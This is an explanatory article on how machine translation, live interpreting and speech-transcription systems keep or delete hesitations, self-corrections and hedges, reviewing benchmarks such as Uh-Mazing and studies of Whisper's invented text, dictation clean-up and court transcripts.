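Neither a human interpreter nor a translation system can work through five questions about every "um" during live speech. So the system's developers make most of the decisions about what to keep before anyone speaks, through the text they train it on and the instructions they give it. For most of the field's history, they have chosen to delete hesitations and self-corrections.

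### How developers taught translation systems to delete

Machine translation models learn from sentences paired with their translations, mostly taken from edited writing. This training data contains very little like "ten, no, sorry, about half past ten", so the models translate such speech less well than clean sentences. Developers used to add a program between speech recognition and translation to delete disfluencies. *Towards Fluent Translations from Disfluent Speech* (Salesky, Burger and colleagues, 2018) reports that this greatly improved the translations, even for news broadcasts and TED talks, where people hesitate less.

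A model that goes straight from audio to translated text has no step where such a program could run, so it has to learn deletion from examples. Salesky and colleagues created examples from 819 Spanish telephone calls whose English translations had kept the speakers' disfluencies. They paid 1,250 online workers to remove fillers, repetitions, false starts and corrections from the translations without changing the meaning, which shortened the average utterance from 11.3 words to 8.2. Fillers made up only 9.5 percent of the deleted words. The workers kept the hedge in "I think it's like that", but they deleted about one utterance in ten entirely. Most of those were sounds such as "mhm", some of which may have been answers.

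Salesky, Sperber and Waibel (2019), in *Fluent Translations from Disfluent Speech in End-to-End Speech Translation*, trained the first model to turn disfluent Spanish speech directly into fluent English text. They compared it with a model trained on the original, disfluent translations, using BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Measured against cleaned translations, the fluent model scored 14.6 and the other model 13.5. Measured against the original translations, the fluent model scored 17.0 and the other 19.6. A laboratory that scores its systems against cleaned translations will therefore tend to prefer the system that deletes more.

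These averages also don't show individual errors. The disfluent model translated one phrase as "you are not sure that you're there", while the fluent model translated it as "you are sure that they are there". At least one is wrong, and a listener couldn't tell that the translation had added or removed the speaker's doubt.

Cleaning the training text did solve a problem. The 2018 models trained on disfluent translations produced utterances 1.25 times as long as the other models' and sometimes included strings such as "it's more, it's easier, no, I mean". A listener would think the speaker was confused, just as jurors may blame a witness for hesitations that the interpreter added.

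*Mind the Pause* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that disfluencies still make much larger language models worse at translating and answering questions. In one of its examples, someone haltingly describes in Bengali what they were thinking about last night, and the audio language model Qwen2-Audio transcribes the sentence as "I will go home."

Live output adds time pressure. Züfle and colleagues argue for generally keeping disfluencies, but they accept that live captions and simultaneous interpreting often work better without them, because each one takes effort to process when the audience has none to spare. A system that says every "uh" aloud also has less time to keep up with the speaker.

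### What the Uh-Mazing benchmark found

Züfle and colleagues built a benchmark called Uh-Mazing to find out what current systems do with disfluencies. It uses the same 80 Switchboard passages on which they compared speech recognizers. The passages run from 17 to 212 words, and the researchers picked each one because it contained several disfluencies. People recruited online translated each passage into Mandarin Chinese, Spanish, Hindi, French, German, Italian, Czech and Modern Standard Arabic, for a total of 640 translations. The translators kept and marked the disfluencies, and a second person checked each translation.

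Human annotators then marked 3,154 stretches of text as errors in the output of four systems. Tower, a translation model, worked from a human transcript, so no speech recognizer could drop anything before translation. Canary and two general language models, Phi-4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, translated directly from audio. About half of the marked stretches were ordinary translation errors, and nearly all the rest involved a disfluency. Deleted disfluencies were the largest single class, with 1,098 stretches. In another 446, the system had added a disfluency or changed one into a different kind.

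The researchers also had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rate the same systems from 0 to 100 on how well they preserved the meaning and the disfluencies. These are its average ratings for Spanish:

| System | Meaning | Disfluencies |
|---|---|---|
| Tower, from a human transcript | 85 | 78 |
| Canary, from audio | 79 | 40 |
| Phi-4, from audio | 75 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, from audio | 82 | 72 |

Canary received a low rating even though, as a speech recognizer, it was more literal than Whisper. It can transcribe a speaker's stumbles in English but mostly omits them when it translates, so the loss probably comes from how its developers trained it to translate, not from a failure to recognize them.

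### How well the scores match human judgment

Most of the benchmark's other results rest on two automatic scores. One is chrF, which measures how many short character strings a translation shares with a human translation. The human translation used here keeps the disfluencies. The other is COMET-Kiwi, a trained model that estimates quality from the source and the translation alone.

Züfle and colleagues checked these scores against human ratings. For any passage, four systems make six pairs, and a score can rank each pair in the same order as the human raters or in the opposite order. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the score ranks 70 percent of pairs in the same order as the raters.

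| Measure | Uses a human translation? | τ with overall human rating | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 as judge | Yes | 0.47 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | No | 0.42 | 71% |
| chrF | Yes | 0.39 | 69% |
| COMET-Kiwi | No | 0.31 | 65% |

The scores are much better at ranking whole systems across many passages. On that task, chrF and the judge with a human translation both reached about 93 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with people, and COMET-Kiwi reached 80. Results also varied by language: in Czech, none of the four measures had a τ above 0.11, barely better than chance. A developer can reasonably use chrF to choose between two systems, but none of these measures can reliably show whether one translation of the worker's answer kept what mattered.

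### What helped without retraining

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to keep disfluencies such as "um", repetitions and hesitations. Züfle and colleagues tested this by giving each model an ordinary translation prompt and then one that added this instruction. The table shows the change in each score, averaged here over the paper's results for the eight languages.

| Model and input | Change in chrF | Change in COMET-Kiwi |
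|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, audio | +10.8 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, human transcript | +4.3 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.2, human transcript | +3.7 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, audio | +5.4 | +6.3 |
| Tower, human transcript | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama, human transcript | −6.1 | −3.0 |
| Phi-4, audio | −8.7 | −26.4 |

The request helped the commercial models keep disfluencies, made little difference to Tower, and made Phi-4's output much worse. Gemini's gain from audio looks larger than it is because its chrF score rose by 38.6 points in Hindi alone. A few restored hesitations can't explain a rise that large, so the ordinary prompt had probably caused another error, such as output in the wrong script.

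Giving the models worked examples was safer than giving them instructions. The researchers added two disfluent passages and their human translations to the prompt, chosen at random from the rest of the benchmark. For Tower, this raised chrF by up to 5 points and changed COMET-Kiwi by less than 0.2. Llama showed the same pattern, with a smaller gain. Because the examples and the test passages came from the same collection, some of the improvement may come from imitating the benchmark's translators in ways unrelated to disfluencies. Beam search, in which a model compares several possible continuations before choosing one, also improved quality, while making sampling more random reduced it.

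### Whether false starts really lower quality

In another test, Züfle and colleagues started with clean English transcripts and put back different kinds of disfluency, separately and in combination. They then had Llama, Tower, Gemini and ChatGPT translate each version. Restoring filled pauses, phrases such as "you know", or both did not measurably change COMET-Kiwi scores. Restoring false starts and self-corrections lowered the scores by 3 to 4 points, whether or not the other kinds of disfluency were also restored.

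If the COMET-Kiwi score is right, an "uh" barely affects translation quality, but a self-correction such as "ten, no, sorry, about half past ten" lowers it. However, COMET-Kiwi's developers trained it mostly on fluent text, so it may score a correct translation of a broken sentence too low. A translation of the worker's whole answer, with both times, could lose points because the abandoned phrase looks like poor writing. A translation that gives only the later time could lose points because part of the source seems to be missing.

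The prompt results support this suspicion. When Gemini and GPT-5.2 kept more disfluencies from human transcripts, their chrF scores rose but their COMET-Kiwi scores fell by 1.2 and 2.6 points. With automatic transcripts, COMET-Kiwi fell by 3.7 and 7.4 points. These drops are of the same order as the 3 to 4 points that the paper attributes to false starts, although some of them may reflect real errors the models made while trying to follow the instruction. The metric probably explains a good part of the drop, but the data don't show how much. Scoring the benchmark's human translations in the same way would help, because a translation system could hardly have caused a drop there.

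The false-start category also includes simple repetitions. For example, the benchmark's clean version of "It would, it would be pirated" is "it would be pirated". The result therefore can't show that corrections of fact, such as the worker's change of time, are the hard part.

### Whether removing hesitations changes how a speaker comes across

Before testing any translations, Züfle and colleagues ran an experiment on emotion to show why disfluencies are worth keeping. Eighteen people judged English passages as audio, as transcripts with disfluencies or as transcripts without them, and no one judged the same passage in two forms. For each passage, they named up to five emotions the speaker seemed to convey and rated the intensity of each from 0 to 5.

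Several negative emotions seemed stronger in the clean transcripts. Removing the disfluencies from a transcript raised the average rating for sadness by 0.29 and for fear by 0.21. Anger and surprise rose more when people could not hear the speaker, by 0.23 and 0.28. Disgust, however, was rated strongest in the audio.

The researchers got these figures by sorting people's answers with an emotion dictionary, which covered 66 percent of the 562 different labels. They also sorted the labels into negative, neutral and positive by computed similarity in meaning, with partly different results. Negative labels made up 30 percent for audio, 39 percent for disfluent transcripts and 34 percent for clean ones. By this count, removing the disfluencies made speakers seem negative less often, though the negative emotions people named were slightly more intense. The effects were very small. Cramér's V, which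 runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.07, and the form of the passage accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in intensity.

The paper's most striking figure, a swing of 71 percentage points, comes from a single passage. Negative labels rose from 23 percent in the audio to 60 percent in the disfluent transcript and 94 percent in the clean one, so more than half of the swing came from losing the voice. A rambling passage about self-help seminars shows the effect of removing disfluencies more clearly. Its share of negative labels was 7 percent with the disfluencies, in both audio and text, and 75 percent without them. But only three people rated each version, so one unusual rater could change these percentages greatly.

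People agreed more often about the general mood of clean transcripts (67 percent) than of disfluent ones (61 percent). Züfle and colleagues take this as evidence that disfluencies are more than noise, but noise would also make people disagree, so the experiment is a weak reason to translate every "uh". The case for keeping the worker's "I think" and "about" doesn't depend on this experiment.

### Live systems that keep too much

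The commercial models in the benchmark were GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The benchmark also gave every system the complete passage, which a simultaneous interpreter never has.

In *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, Ding (2026) found nearly the opposite fault in live commercial products. The study compared the February 2026 versions of five systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all interpreting from English into Chinese. The material was a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. Most systems carried over far more of the speaker's disfluencies in the interview than in the speech, which made their Chinese heavy and hard to follow.

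On a subject where the two sides mostly agreed, the speaker said, "You know, I think, I think, you know, we probably, probably agreed." One system reproduced nearly all of it, including a literal Chinese "you know" in both places. Ding recommends a version that is roughly "Most of it, we perhaps both agree with." It removes the repetitions and both uses of "I think" but keeps one hedge, "perhaps."

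The two studies disagree partly because they count different things as errors. Uh-Mazing's annotators treated a missing disfluency as an error, while Ding's raters marked translations down for keeping disfluencies "unnecessarily". A translation that kept half of the speaker's disfluencies could lose points in both studies. Timing may also matter, because a live system often has to translate the start of a sentence before it is clear which words the speaker will abandon.

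Output free of disfluencies doesn't show that a system has conveyed the speaker's meaning. One of Ding's five systems did filter out disfluencies in the interview, but it scored worse on meaning there than all 26 interpreters. In the speech, it turned a sentence about Google's Sycamore quantum computer into one about Google becoming a towering tree.

Spontaneous speech was harder for the machines in general. The best system had better meaning scores than 22 of the 26 interpreters on the first half of the speech and 21 on the second. In the interview, the best system on the first half beat only 3 interpreters, and the best on the second half beat 10. In the first half of the interview, the three best systems averaged 11 serious distortions of meaning and almost no serious omissions, while the four interpreters with the closest overall scores averaged about six of each. A dispatcher may notice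 that a detail is missing and ask about it, but has no reason to question a wrong time.

Ding used only one recording of each kind, so the difference could come from the speakers or the interview's faster pace, as well as from the lack of a script. Ding was also one of the two raters, and the machine output was sometimes easy to recognize.

### Corrections that arrive late

A live system can badly mistranslate a speaker's self-correction. *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Warsaw experiment in which two commercial systems, two EU-accredited interpreters and two students interpreted the same event in June 2025. The lecturer began to quote an American claim as "America is...", said "sorry", and started again with "The Pacific is our ocean". The accredited interpreters waited a moment and gave only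 the corrected quotation. One system produced only the Polish word for "one". The other rendered the passage as a statement that America was sorry and a request to go around the Pacific.

That system treated the editing term as part of the claim. If it did the same with the worker's answer, the dispatcher might hear that the courier had apologized. In the samples Korybski and colleagues analysed, human interpreters made ten times as many successful repairs of this kind as the machines.

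The interpreters could do this because they were speaking a little behind the lecturer. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025) gives the average delay in simultaneous interpreting as between 2 and 5 seconds. At an ordinary pace of 160 words a minute, the worker needs a little over two seconds to get from "ten" to the end of "half past ten". A system with a one-second delay will already have said "ten" by then, but one that stays three seconds behind will hear the whole correction before it has to say a time.

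Many simultaneous systems can't change what they have already produced, even when the output is text. *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (2025) gives a language model a set of actions to choose from as each word arrives. One is to drop fillers, repetitions, false starts and self-corrections. But the model can only add to its earlier output, so it can drop "ten" only if it hasn't translated it yet. The model's instructions also group factual corrections with fillers like "um", so it would drop the worker's first answer even if the dispatcher needed it.

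A newer paper, *Learning When to Commit from Partial Speech for End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026), tries to teach a model when to wait by using the model's own translation of the complete audio as a guide to how much it could safely have translated earlier. This may make the model more cautious in the middle of a sentence, but it still can't tell from the word "ten" that "no, sorry" will follow. The researchers also had to clean up some of the Chinese translations they used for training, because the model had added polite offers to translate more audio. In a live call, a listener could mistake such an offer for the speaker's own words.

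Suppose the dispatcher speaks German. The right output depends on how far the system has got when the correction arrives.

| State of the German output | What the system can say | In English |
|---|---|---|
| It has not yet given a time | "Ich glaube, er ist gegen halb elf losgefahren." | I think he left at about half past ten. |
| It has not yet given a time, but the first answer matters | "Ich glaube, er ist um zehn, nein, Entschuldigung, gegen halb elf losgefahren." | I think he left at ten, no, sorry, about half past ten. |
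| It has just said "Ich glaube, er ist um zehn" | "... nein, Entschuldigung, gegen halb elf losgefahren." | ... no, sorry, about half past ten. |
| It has finished a sentence with the wrong time | "Korrektur des Sprechers: nicht um zehn, sondern gegen halb elf." | Speaker's correction: not at ten but at about half past ten. |

The correction is easier to handle in German because the main verb, "losgefahren", comes last, so the sentence is still unfinished when the correction arrives. But the system has to translate the replacement as a whole. Germans call 10:30 "half eleven", so a system that keeps the word for ten and adds "half" will announce 9:30.

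The last version identifies who made the correction. Without that label, the dispatcher might assume that the software had misheard. Court interpreters announce their own slips to prevent the same kind of confusion. If a retraction comes much later, such as "Forget what I told you about the courier", the system should simply translate it in full, however casual it sounds.

Captions allow another solution, because a system can replace text already on the screen, as in *Persistent Delivery Optimization for Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with Revisions* (2026). But a dispatcher who reads "10:00" and looks away will miss the change, so the new time should be visibly marked for a while. Tests can also miss this problem. Ding scored only the final text on the screen, so a system would not have been penalized for showing the wrong time for several seconds before fixing it.

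### Fillers and hedges with no direct equivalent

Languages have different filler words. Many Spanish speakers use "este", which means "this", and Mandarin speakers often use a word for "that". If a system translates these words literally, the speaker will seem to be pointing at something. The literal "you know" in Ding's Chinese example is the same kind of mistake.

Position can change as well. Züfle and colleagues compared the English passages with the human translations and found that fewer than 8 percent of discourse markers, such as "you know", kept the same grammatical surroundings in any of the eight languages. So if a hesitation is worth keeping, the system should use a sound that speakers of the other language make and put it where they would hesitate. In Spanish, a short "eh" would do for the worker's "uh". A silent pause is riskier, because the dispatcher may think the system is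 slow.

Hedges need more care because they must stay attached to the right claim. At the Warsaw event, a speaker gave a film as a second example and said in Polish that it was, "it seems to me", equally well known. Both systems translated this to say the example was equally familiar "to me". They kept every word of the hedge but turned an uncertain claim about what people know into a statement about the speaker. Korybski and colleagues think an interpreter could have left this hedge out with little loss. That is reasonable for a remark about a film's fame, but not for the worker's "I think" when a fee depends on the time.

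### When fluent output serves listeners better

Interpreting scholars mostly recommend fluent output, at least for conferences. Sperber and colleagues at Apple draw on a standard handbook's advice that interpreters should convey what the speaker meant, even where this differs from what the speaker said. Interpreters following this advice remove hesitations and needless repetition. If a speaker says "million" but obviously means "billion", interpreters either correct it silently or say that they are unsure. They leave deliberate rudeness and bad arguments unchanged.

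One reason to correct a speaker's mistake silently is that listeners may blame the interpreter for it and stop trusting the interpretation. They would probably be even quicker to blame a machine. A dispatcher who hears a synthetic voice say "at ten, no, sorry" could easily mistake the self-correction for a software fault.

Fantinuoli points out that listeners in surveys also rank fluency among their highest priorities, along with accuracy and completeness. Fluency here includes pace, intonation and well-placed pauses, which help people understand. They also make an interpretation seem more accurate, so a smooth voice can make people trust a wrong translation.

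A translation can be fluent and still sound uncertain. Fantinuoli describes a business meeting in which a system gets the names and figures right but obscures the cues that show whether a decision is tentative or final. A good interpreter would keep such cues in a fluent sentence, like "I think he left at about half past ten".

It is less clear whether machines should also correct speakers silently. Interpreting scholars disagree about how readily a human should correct a speaker, and Sperber and colleagues suggest that users may not want a machine to do so, or may want it only if the screen shows the change. But Züfle and colleagues leave open whether a translated hesitation means the same thing to listeners in another language. If it doesn't, a system that keeps every "um" could also give the wrong impression of the speaker.

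In a talk, guided tour or briefing, a live system should normally drop fillers and repetitions, keep hedges, and give only the corrected version of anything the speaker corrects before the system translates it. It should keep more when a listener has to judge an individual answer, as a doctor or an insurance investigator does. Speakers usually take turns in those conversations, so the system can wait until each turn ends before translating. If someone says "ten, no, sorry, about half past ten", the system will have the correction before it has to decide whether to include "ten".

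## Producing transcripts and dictated text

Software that writes down speech can usually wait for the end of a sentence, so it can take a correction into account before producing text. Whether it should keep the correction depends on whether it is transcribing or taking dictation. A transcript records what somebody said, while dictation produces the text that the speaker wants written. If an insurance investigator records a worker saying "ten, no, half past ten", the transcript should contain both times. If the worker is dictating a message for a dispatcher, "no, half past ten" is an instruction to replace "ten", so the message should contain only the second time.

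The same speech recognition model often produces both transcripts and dictated text, and the audio may sound the same for both, so someone has to tell the software which one to produce.

### What "verbatim" and "clean" can mean

*Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026) divides transcripts into verbatim ones and "intended" ones, which keep only the speaker's fluent content. Legal transcripts are a kind of verbatim transcript that keeps the speaker's words and grammar and typically marks a break in the sentence with a dash.

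"Clean" is a vaguer label. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) clean a sentence in steps, removing fillers, then broken-off words, then repeated words and finally repeated phrases. Their cleanest version of one sentence is "He wanted to, they were having a ball", which still has a false start. These steps would leave "ten" in the worker's answer, but Wagner and colleagues' intended style would remove it.

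| Convention | The worker's answer |
|---|---|
| Verbatim | "I, uh, I think he left at ten, no, sorry, about half past ten." |
| Legal | "I -- uh, I think he left at ten -- no, sorry -- about half past ten." |
| Clean, without fillers and repetitions | "I think he left at ten, no, sorry, about half past ten." |
| Clean, intended speech only | "I think he left at about half past ten." |
| Dictated message | "I think he left at about half past ten." |

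The last two rows match, but they would differ if the worker took back a whole statement: "I think he left at about half past ten. No, delete that, I'll check the log." The dictated message should be "I'll check the log." A transcript of a conversation, even a clean one, should keep both the estimate and the retraction because the listener heard both.

### How a system comes to keep or drop disfluencies

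Most developers never choose a convention explicitly. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts in mixed styles, so the model learned both to write hesitations and to omit them. Wagner and colleagues reproduced the effect by training copies of a medium-sized Whisper on different mixtures. When 15 to 85 percent of the examples were verbatim, the models wrote some disfluencies and dropped others, and users could not control which.

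The researchers then tagged the start of each training example with the convention it followed. When only 10 percent of the examples were verbatim, the model's F1 score for disfluencies was 2 percent without tags and about 80 percent with them. In another test they trained only the tags, using only English, and the score on German rose from 10 to 79 percent. The original model could evidently already detect most of those hesitations but left them out.

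Without a tag, small differences in processing can determine whether the worker's "uh" stays in the transcript. When Whisper generated ten candidate transcripts of a disfluent passage from a meeting, the two least similar typically differed by about 15 percent of their characters. The candidates for clearly read audiobooks were typically identical.

Whether a transcript includes hesitations also depends on the service's settings. McGuire (2025) reports in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* that AssemblyAI and Deepgram left out filler words unless the customer asked for them. Of the six services that Mei and colleagues ran in October 2023, most removed fillers and broken-off words by default, but Amazon's kept both. Most kept repeated words, but Whisper sometimes removed them.

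Even a setting that keeps disfluencies may keep only some kinds. McGuire turned such settings on and had five systems transcribe 22 non-native speakers telling a story in English. Whisper had no such setting, so McGuire gave it a prompt containing "um" and "uh". The last column shows how closely each system's wording matched the speech in passages where speakers revised what they were saying.

| System | Fillers written (157 spoken) | Repetitions kept (of 40) | Accuracy on revisions |
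|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-2 | 155 | 9 | 60.8% |
| Rev AI V2 | 152 | 32 | 81.0% |
| Speechmatics Ursa 2 | 132 | 26 | 77.4% |
| Deepgram Nova-2 | 112 | 31 | 80.9% |
| Whisper large-v3, prompted | 64 | 25 | 80.5% |

AssemblyAI wrote nearly every "um" but lost most of the repetitions and did worst on revisions, so a customer who saw the "um"s would reasonably but wrongly assume that the transcript was verbatim. In some recordings, AssemblyAI and Rev AI also wrote more fillers than the speaker had said.

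These models date from 2022 to 2024, but newer ones still differ. According to *UMAI* (2026), Qwen3-ASR wrote 713 fillers on a test set containing 3,072. *Mind the Pause*, however, found that recognizers often kept fillers, repetitions and false starts in Bengali, Hindi and Marathi.

Formatting can also change how exact a claim looks. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) found that two newer AssemblyAI models turned about 41 percent of number words into digits. Changing "about half past ten" to "about 10:30" keeps the hedge but makes the time look more like a reading from a clock.

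### What dictation software does with a correction

Mansoor and colleagues, who work for a company that makes dictation software, tested eleven systems in October and November 2026. One person read aloud 106 messages written for the study, sometimes repeating words or correcting a slip. The researchers compared each system's output with the script, which stands for what the speaker meant to send, and with a version of the script corrected to match what the speaker actually said. The two texts differed in 85 of the messages.

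Two of the systems, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime, write every word by default, including fillers, repeats and false starts. Google's Smart mode and ElevenLabs' "no_verbatim" setting remove these, and Smart mode also adds punctuation and structure. The table gives word error rates for the 73 messages recorded in a quiet room.

| System and setting | Against the script | Against what the reader said |
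|---|---|---|
| Gemini, default | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini, Smart mode | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| ElevenLabs, default | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| ElevenLabs, no_verbatim | 5.1% | 4.5% |

Smart mode is clearly better for dictation. For transcription, Gemini's default setting did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. ElevenLabs' clean-up setting scored better on both counts, and Mansoor and colleagues conclude that most of the extra words in its default output were never spoken. However, they left fillers and broken-off words out of both texts, so some of those extra words may be "um"s that the system transcribed correctly.

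Clean-up can fail badly in another language. On 20 clips of Saudi Arabic, ElevenLabs' error rate rose from 34.8 to 66.0 percent when the no_verbatim setting was on. Removing disfluencies could hardly account for such a large rise on its own, so the setting probably damaged words the speakers meant to keep.

None of these figures shows how often a system picks the right time when someone says "ten, no, sorry, about half past ten". Leaving in "ten, no, sorry" would add three errors to a test of 10,776 words, or less than 0.03 percentage points. The self-corrections were also slips by someone reading a script. People composing a message as they speak change their minds about the content too, and they use words that are not always corrections:

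- **"No" as content.** In "The answer is no, sorry, we close at ten", the speaker uses the same "no, sorry" as the worker, but it is the message. Software that treats it as an editing term might write "We close at ten", which no longer refuses anything.
- **"Actually" as emphasis.** "He left at ten, actually half past" replaces a time. "He actually left at ten" insists on one, perhaps because somebody else had said eleven.
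- **A quoted correction.** Someone might dictate, "The driver told me ten, no, half past ten, so I don't trust either time." Tidying the driver's words leaves only one time, and the end of the sentence stops making sense.

One useful check is whether the words after the possible editing term could replace something before it. "Half past ten" can replace "ten", but "we close at ten" can't replace anything in "The answer is". The quoted correction passes this check but still has to stay, so the software also has to interpret the rest of the sentence.

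When the software isn't sure, it should leave the words in. A leftover "ten, no, sorry" looks odd on the screen, so the speaker will probably notice and delete it. A wrong deletion leaves a smooth sentence that the speaker may send without noticing the mistake. If the speaker is driving and can't see the screen, the software can read the message back before sending it.

### Stuttered and aphasic speech

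The choice of convention matters most to people who are disfluent all the time. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026) reports that people who stutter prefer intended transcripts for communication, while speech therapists rely on verbatim ones for clinical work. Few papers on recognizing atypical speech state which kind of transcript the system should produce. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) warns that a system ranked best for stuttered speech may simply be removing the stutter without any indication that it has done so.

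Mei and colleagues asked a very small sample of six people with aphasia which version of a sentence they preferred. All six chose the cleanest, which they felt came closest to what they had meant to say. Some people earlier in their recovery were also interested in less cleaned transcripts as a record of their progress.

Cleaning up the speech doesn't solve the accuracy problem. The researchers ran 4,342 recordings of people with aphasia and 1,843 of people without it through the six services. They removed fillers, fragments and repetitions before scoring, so services weren't penalized for omitting them. Every service still did worse on aphasic speech, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Rev AI had the lowest error rates, at 12 percent for speakers with aphasia and 6 percent for the others.

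The average covers large differences among people with aphasia. Across the services, the error rate was about 12 percent for anomic aphasia, a mild form in which speech stays fluent, and 31 percent for global aphasia, the most severe. Someone with global aphasia therefore gets a much less reliable transcript and may find it harder to check and correct.

### Text invented during pauses

A recognizer can also write sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive, through Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) recounts that about 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and that 38 percent of these fabrications were harmful. Some described violence, and others made up associations or implied false authority. When one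 speaker described falling ill with "a fairly serious strain of viral something", Whisper added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics".

Whisper invented text more often when speakers paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do. Its text-writing component works like a language model guided by the audio, and when the audio provides little information, it tends to continue with whatever text is likely. If the worker stops for five seconds after "I think he left at", a cautious listener would take the pause as a sign that the worker is struggling to continue, but Whisper might fill it with a plausible sentence.

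Mei and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, found 56 cases of invented text in Whisper's transcripts, 53 of them for speakers with aphasia. They found none in transcripts from the other five services. The problem could still affect many patients, because a medical transcription tool built on Whisper had by then handled more than 7 million doctor visits.

Asking Whisper to transcribe more disfluencies can make it invent more text. Without a prompt, it transcribed only 2.5 percent of the fillers in McGuire's recordings. When McGuire added the prompt "include filler words um uh", the transcript of one speaker's story about a suitcase mix-up ended with a YouTube-style sign-off the speaker never said.

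Later systems invent less text, at least during silence. In Mansoor and colleagues' test, OpenAI's older Whisper service produced text for all ten clips without speech, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching," while its newer GPT-Live-Transcribe and streaming Whisper produced none. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version of Whisper retrained for verbatim output. It produced no harmful inventions on the recordings from Koenecke's study but repeated text in a loop on ten of them. The silent clips are a weaker test than those recordings because they contain no speech that stops and restarts.

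The older models also remain in wide use. Zolkepli reports that Whisper large-v3 gets about 4.6 million downloads a month and that it produced words for 26 of 42 silent clips. Other developers train new models on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out invented text, so the training data may contain no examples in which the correct transcript is empty.

Some remedies for invented words also remove real speech. One developer added recordings without speech to the training of a Malay version of Whisper, which then wrote words for only 17 percent of the silent clips. But it also wrote nothing for 58 percent of clips in which a word or phrase really was repeated. Those clips were artificial, but a model that does this could delete much of what a person who stutters says.

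Another common remedy is a filter that discards audio it classifies as silent. Mansoor and colleagues' own installation of Whisper stopped producing text from silent audio when used with the Silero filter, but its error rate on whispered speech rose from 10 to 51 percent. Another filter, TEN, barely harmed the transcription of whispered speech but let through two of the ten silent clips.

Zolkepli had more success by training Whisper on both silence and recordings of a synthetic voice saying phrases like "thank you for watching". The model then invented text on 2 percent of silent clips, down from 62 percent, and recognized more of these phrases when they were actually spoken. On a harder set of real recordings without voices, it still wrote words almost half the time.

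### When a transcript becomes evidence

Readers may treat a police interview transcript or court record as the speaker's exact words. Hertfordshire Constabulary in England has already piloted the use of AI to generate witness statements and reports, according to a 2025 evaluation cited in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026).

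Their own example of ordinary speech is "he was- he wore a bla- dark grey coat". An intended transcript would read "He wore a dark grey coat." If a witness says this and the suspect owns a black coat, both sides will want to know that the witness started to say something that sounded like "black".

Wormald and Harrington tested CrisperWhisper, a system built for verbatim output, on five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. It correctly transcribed 93 percent of filled pauses and roughly three quarters of repeated or abandoned phrases, but only 30 to 56 percent of repeated words and words broken off partway, such as "bla-". It therefore kept most instances of "uh", which the eyewitness studies found to be a poor guide to a witness's accuracy, but often lost the broken-off words that can show a speaker started to give a different answer. Even these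 figures may be too high, because the researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting the system's own output.

Accuracy also varied widely between speakers. The most disfluent man mostly said "uh" and "um", and his transcript was about as accurate as most. The second most disfluent man often broke off or repeated words and articulated loosely, and his transcript had an error rate of 32 percent. The best transcript had an error rate of 3 percent. These were good recordings made in a quiet room, which a police force can't count on. A court can therefore learn little about one witness's transcript from an average accuracy figure.

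A written witness statement is closer to dictation than to a transcript, because the witness signs it as their own account. But the witness may not have chosen the words. If a worker says in an interview, "I think the courier left at about 10:30", and software changes this to "The courier left at 10:30", the worker may sign the statement without noticing the change. A lawyer could later produce camera footage of the courier leaving at 10:38 and ask why the worker's sworn time was wrong.

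Court records need the stricter convention because appeal judges and others who never heard the testimony often have little else to rely on. *SpeechSpectrum* lists hesitations and false starts among the things a court stenographer has to preserve. Transcription software also needs an equivalent of the court interpreter's "interpreter correction", such as a mark on low-confidence words. Otherwise, readers can mistake a recognition error for the witness's own.

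### Keeping the original within reach

The most important precaution is to keep the audio, which can often be used to restore what a clean transcript left out. Wagner and colleagues trained their model to use the audio to put disfluencies back into a clean transcript. The model can also locate words in disfluent speech to within about a tenth of a second on average, which is accurate enough to link a line of text to the moment the speaker said it.

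An organization that expects disputes should store a verbatim version from the start, alongside the one people will normally read. For the worker's answer, the file could contain the following.

| Stored item | Content |
|---|---|
| Audio | The recording, linked to the text word by word |
| Verbatim text | "I, uh, I think he left at ten, no, sorry, about half past ten." |
| Reading text | "I think he left at [corrected] about half past ten." |
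| Label | "Fillers and repeated words removed. Corrections, long pauses and unclear words marked." |

A transcript's label should list what the software removed, since "clean" can mean at least two things. The transcript then doesn't need to mark every missing "uh", which would be as distracting as the "uh" itself. It should still mark each withdrawn answer, long silence and word the system may have misheard. Clicking "[corrected]" should play the audio from just before the withdrawn answer.

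When someone dictates a message, the recording and verbatim draft should stay with the speaker, who can use them to recover a phrase the software deleted by mistake. If they are sent with the message, the recipient can find everything the speaker decided not to send.

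## Writing summaries and notes

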